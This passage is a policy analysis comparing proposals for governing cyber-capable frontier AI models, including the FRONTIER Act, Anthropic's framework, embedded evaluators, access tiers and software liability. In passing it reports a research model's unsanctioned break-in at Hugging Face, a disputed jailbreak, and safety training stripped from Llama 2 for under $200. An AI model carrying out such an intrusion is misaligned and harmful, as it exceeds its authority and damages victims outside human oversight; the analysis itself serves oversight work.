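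The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover development and internal use as well as release. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, which went to two House committees in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophe using the same high thresholds for deaths, injuries and dollar damage as California's SB 53. One example is a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The break-in at Hugging Face did far less damage than these thresholds require. But an order depends on future risk, so Commerce could have cited the break-in as evidence that the model was likely to do worse.

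If the act had been in force on 12 June, when Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic, Commerce would first have had to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger was too urgent for that. The order would have had to describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. Anthropic could have asked for a hearing within 10 days. Commerce would then have had 30 days to decide, and would have had to show that the evidence supported its order.

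That is much better than a letter without details, but the appeal is slow. The first, provisional order could have lasted 45 days, until 27 July, whereas Commerce lifted its actual order on 30 June. In the meantime, no court could have stopped the provisional order unless Anthropic argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. The Secretary who issued the order could choose the hearing officer. Ordinary court review begins only after a final order, which lasts 90 days unless the Secretary renews it. Letting a judge review a provisional order after two weeks would fix most of these problems, and the order could stay in force while the judge decided.

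The act would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out using export controls for this purpose again. An official could still get around the rule by citing a different danger, such as foreign spies learning from the model.

Under the act, publishing a model's weights counts as deployment, so the Commerce Department could block an open-weight release in advance. An order issued after release would bind only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, not everyone who had downloaded the model. The act also covers foreign developers, but the US government would have trouble collecting a fine of up to $10 million a day from a company in Beijing.

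The act applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and officials may raise that threshold but not lower it. To keep covering models with dangerous hacking skills, they would need to lower it. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, even an unchanged threshold will miss more of the dangerous ones.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would write the detailed rules, most of them within 180 days. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill creates this office in a single line of its definitions. Taxpayers would have to pay for enough specialists to run the office, and developers would pay for yearly audits.

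Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a similar power, with a right to challenge decisions in federal court. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the main dispute was over who should run the safety tests, and that nobody had published a text by mid-September. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats, so the bill might not cover hacking. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). CSIS prefers a compulsory 30-day review before release, with tests for 10 to 15 dangerous skills and about as many kinds of misbehaviour. It wants a high bar for any further delay.

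Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) offers lawmakers several designs, one of which would let an agency act only if the developer hasn't published its reports, the outside evaluator was unqualified or lacked time and access, or an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own view of the risk. This would protect developers from an official with a grudge, but it would also have stopped Commerce from acting on Amazon's report in June until an evaluator agreed, even if the jailbreak had been as serious as officials claimed. The blocking powers Anthropic proposes apply only to deployment, so they would not have covered the research model that broke into Hugging Face.

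After June, the fear that officials would abuse such powers is hard to dismiss. The libertarian Cato Institute argued for treating like cases alike, which would have meant sending letters to other companies with similar models. Anthropic's framework includes a similar rule. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for legislation because a law would bind the next administration as well as this one. A law can't remove political motives, but it gives courts a standard for reviewing decisions.

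### Outside verification

Officials can use a blocking power sensibly only if they know what a model can do. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by Commerce. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), the verifiers could see unredacted material at any time. They would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. In a document about an earlier draft, Trahan's office (2026) defended private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

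The verifiers would judge whether a developer has reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Nobody knows how to weigh the two for a model that might help cure a disease and might also help shut down a power grid. Two honest verifiers could reach opposite answers, and a developer could look for a lenient one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random. The bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. That may be necessary for anyone to take the job, but it means the main penalty for careless work would be losing their licence.

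ARI, an advocacy group in Washington, wants independent checks before models are released, built around safety cases, and cites energy and aviation as precedents. Those industries are a good model for documenting evidence and assumptions, but a weaker one for security, because attackers, unlike bad weather, will look for whatever the safety case left out. ARI accepts that safety cases can't stop capabilities from spreading through published research.

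ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations and would override state safeguards. The sponsors' summary names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the state laws they intend the bill to override. Anthropic thinks Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework.

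Two developers have already given outside evaluators access. Anthropic described its arrangement in October in *An update on independent evaluators*. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with access like that of employees | Each organisation works within an agreed scope |
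| Right to publish | Anthropic can't veto their reports | They publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

METR's access at Anthropic is more valuable than OpenAI's arrangement, because people with broad access to a company can notice problems that nobody asked them to look for. The investigators OpenAI invited after the July break-in had no mandate to examine its safeguards. An advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that it involves different organisations, and one may catch what another misses. Anthropic has other evaluators too, but they get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

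Redaction is a weakness of both. In November, METR published an assessment of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement on the central point.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. But bank examiners work for the government, and the bank can't send them away. Embedding a few people is a small burden on a developer, so a law could reasonably require it and bar the developer from ending the arrangement.

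### Common rules for early access

Four employees of the communications company Comcast, writing for Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, argue that no company should decide alone who gets a cyber-capable model first. They propose "Responsible Advanced Access", a public framework that answers five questions:

- Who is eligible?
- What must participants do in return?
- In what order do they get access?
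- Who coordinates the process?
- Who sets the rules, and what happens to people who break them?

Eligibility would depend on risk, with priority for organisations whose failure would harm national security, the economy or public safety. The paper argues that no licensing regime is needed, because existing bodies such as NIST could bring companies and agencies together. It warns that private selection leaves gaps, because no developer knows all the software that phone networks, power grids and banks depend on. Private selection also gives some companies an unexplained advantage over competitors.

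The main evidence for these proposals is the history of coordinated disclosure. In the early years, researchers sometimes published flaws immediately, software makers sometimes denied them, and users suffered. Shared rules gave software makers time to write patches and researchers legal protection.

The comparison with vulnerability disclosure fails because those seeking access to a model have less bargaining power. A researcher who finds a flaw can publish it, so the software maker has a good reason to cooperate. A hospital that wants early access to Mythos has no comparable leverage over Anthropic. Voluntary rules would need another source of pressure, perhaps governments that buy the models in large quantities.

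Developers would have to pay for vetting and monitoring, and operators would have to fix more flaws sooner. The paper suggests that governments may need to help, as they eventually did with disclosure. Comcast would probably qualify under the paper's own criteria. That doesn't make the criteria bad, but someone who has no network to protect should help write the final version.

### Government help for chosen defenders

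Published criteria do little to help a water company that has nobody to run the model. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt therefore want the US government to take the lead. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, they define differential access as shaping who can use cyber-capable models so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers.

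The National Cyber Director and the National Security Council would convene a task force to identify the most important systems. The Director and the White House budget office would then negotiate access to current and future models for federal agencies, their contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt say that the companies' programmes concentrate on finding flaws and do too little to help operators fix them. Glasswing also doesn't cover software that government agencies wrote or commissioned for their own use, which only the government can repair. The memo directs help to hospitals and utilities that can't shut down to install every patch. They could use AI tools to decide which flaws to fix first and how to protect unpatched machines, for example by disconnecting them from the internet.

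Cost is a serious obstacle because Mythos, according to the memo, costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. A hospital that needs a model to monitor its network all day may find a cheaper model more useful than the best one. The memo therefore recommends that the agreements include cheaper models, but it does not estimate the programme's cost.

The plan also depends on the government that cut off Mythos 5 in June, and it does not guarantee access for allies. The task force would include intelligence agencies, which sometimes prefer to keep a flaw secret and use it for spying.

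The United States already has a process for deciding whether to disclose a zero-day or keep it secret, and Aspen Digital mentions such processes as an example of balancing public and security interests. But that process was designed for individual flaws, when discovery was slow. If several models can find the same flaw within weeks, keeping it secret brings less benefit and leaves more people exposed. CSIS also thinks the speed of AI-assisted discovery calls for a change in the old practice. A programme of this kind should have to report every flaw it finds in other people's software to the maintainers by a fixed deadline.

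### Access tiers for all AI systems

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes tiers of access for all AI systems, not only those that are good at hacking. The first tier, for learning, would contain deliberately limited models that anyone could download. The second, for research and development, would require identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. The third would contain frontier models. Only vetted organisations could use them, and developers could not publish their weights.

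A system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its declared purpose and safety record. If these indicate different tiers, the highest applies. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers using criteria from an international standards organisation. To explain the ban on frontier weights, they cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200.

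Taken literally, the scheme would deny ordinary customers the best models, although most of them want help with documents and spreadsheets. A model that can direct subordinate agents moves towards the top tier, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI sells to the public, can do that. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid shutting out these customers by restricting only certain requests. Tiers for hacking tasks alone would provide much of the same protection and restrict ordinary customers far less.

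Toh and Jain compare their proposed standards organisation with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical rules that let computers communicate. Companies follow those rules because otherwise their equipment wouldn't work with other companies' equipment. But a developer that ignored the access tiers would have no such technical problem and might gain customers.

Licensing people who handle dangerous pathogens looks like a better precedent for the top tier, and Anthropic's framework calls for such vetting in biology. But few people need a dangerous pathogen for their everyday work, while frontier models have millions of everyday users. A laboratory can also lock its samples away, but nobody can control access to Kimi K3.1 Pro now that its weights are public.

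### Better software and help for small operators

A resilience-first approach assumes that capable attackers will emerge regardless of the rules on models, so governments would focus most of their effort on protecting the systems under attack. CSIS proposes starting with the government's own purchases. Companies in Project Glasswing would help federal agencies write minimum security requirements, which would apply six months later to all software that the government or its contractors buy. Congress would pay to help open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities.

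The second half of Anthropic's framework, which is more detailed, would fund engineers to work at water utilities, school districts and regional hospitals. Critical infrastructure operators would have to install patches on schedules adjusted to what each sector can manage. The national cybersecurity agency would get enough money to handle 10 to 100 times as many vulnerability reports as it does now, each within a week. Makers of software for critical systems would have to announce when they will stop supporting it.

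This would help where access programmes help least. An engineer who gets a hospital to install updates monthly instead of quarterly helps protect it against attacks using any AI model, including future ones.

Software liability would put pressure on manufacturers to write more secure code. Many licences disclaim responsibility for damage, so a company that sells careless code may lose little when an attacker exploits it. The US National Cybersecurity Strategy of 2023 proposed a law to stop powerful software makers from disclaiming all liability. The law would have protected companies that followed secure development practices, and would not have held volunteers responsible for open-source code that a company built into its product. Congress has not passed such a law.

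The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates only individuals. A patient injured by a faulty device could claim, whereas the hospital could not use the directive to recover lost income.

AI may strengthen the case for liability. If a cheap model can find a flaw in an afternoon, a manufacturer that never looked for it has a weak excuse. But under liability, small software companies might struggle to pay for insurance and lawyers even if their code is fairly good. Protecting companies that follow a published standard from liability would reduce that problem.

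Relying on resilience alone is difficult because replacing the old control systems in power and water plants takes years, while open-weight models catch up within months. CSIS warns that upgrading these systems will be expensive and often needs a solution built for one site. Good defences also don't stop every attack, and the agents got into Hugging Face even though it is a capable technology company.

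### No special rules for models

Another option is to leave models unrestricted and punish people who misuse them. The objections Provos and Uren raised to restricted access suggest this approach. The best evidence for this view is how soon K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which meant the restrictions gained less time than their supporters had hoped.

Chilson and Thierer (2026), in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, argue that unexplained shutdowns will make companies delay useful products. They oppose a licensing system like that of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States, but they ask Congress to pass a law on frontier models with clear standards and civilian control.

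A reader of their post replied that the real FDA is mostly a predictable route to approval, and that Anthropic got only the power to pull a product. That is a fair point about June, but drugs are a poor guide to how long a model's review should take. Testing a medicine can take years. Open-weight models would probably match a new model before even a one-year review ended.

Having no special rules would cost the government nothing at first, but the victims of attacks would bear the losses. Existing law is also poorly suited to a break-in that nobody ordered, such as the one at Hugging Face. The victim's best hope is a negligence claim, which they can bring only after the damage is done.

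### Five questions for each proposal

The table describes each proposal as its authors wrote it. "Open weights" and "foreign developers" ask whether the proposal could restrict them.

| Proposal | Internal use? | Open weights? | Foreign developers? | Faster patching? | Appeal after a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Before release only | On paper | No | Developer yes, user no |
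| Anthropic's framework | Reporting only | Before release only | Not specified | Yes | Developer yes, user no |
| Embedded assessors | Yes, at two companies | No | No | No | Not applicable |
| Common access standards | No | No | Not specified | Indirectly | No procedure |
| Government differential access | No | No | No | Yes | No procedure |
| Access tiers | Only through a limit on capability | Yes, at the frontier | Through an international body | No | No procedure for assigning tiers |
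| Resilience and liability | No | No, but defends against them | No, but defends against their models | Yes | Not applicable |
| No special rules | Only after harm | Only after harm | Hard to reach | No | Nothing to appeal against; companies can still refuse users |

Only Anthropic's framework combines the power to block models with a serious plan for patching, but that power does not cover internal use. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use but would not help anyone install patches. Lawmakers could combine the two, since neither rules out the other.

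All of these arrangements serve refused users poorly. When OpenAI found a fault in its verification process and removed people's access, it told them to reapply. A hospital that loses access in the middle of an attack can't wait long for an answer. Developers could promise refused users a brief explanation and a second decision by someone who wasn't involved in the first. An organisation under attack would get both within two days. Developers would have to keep some reasons vague, because a criminal could use a detailed explanation to write a better application.
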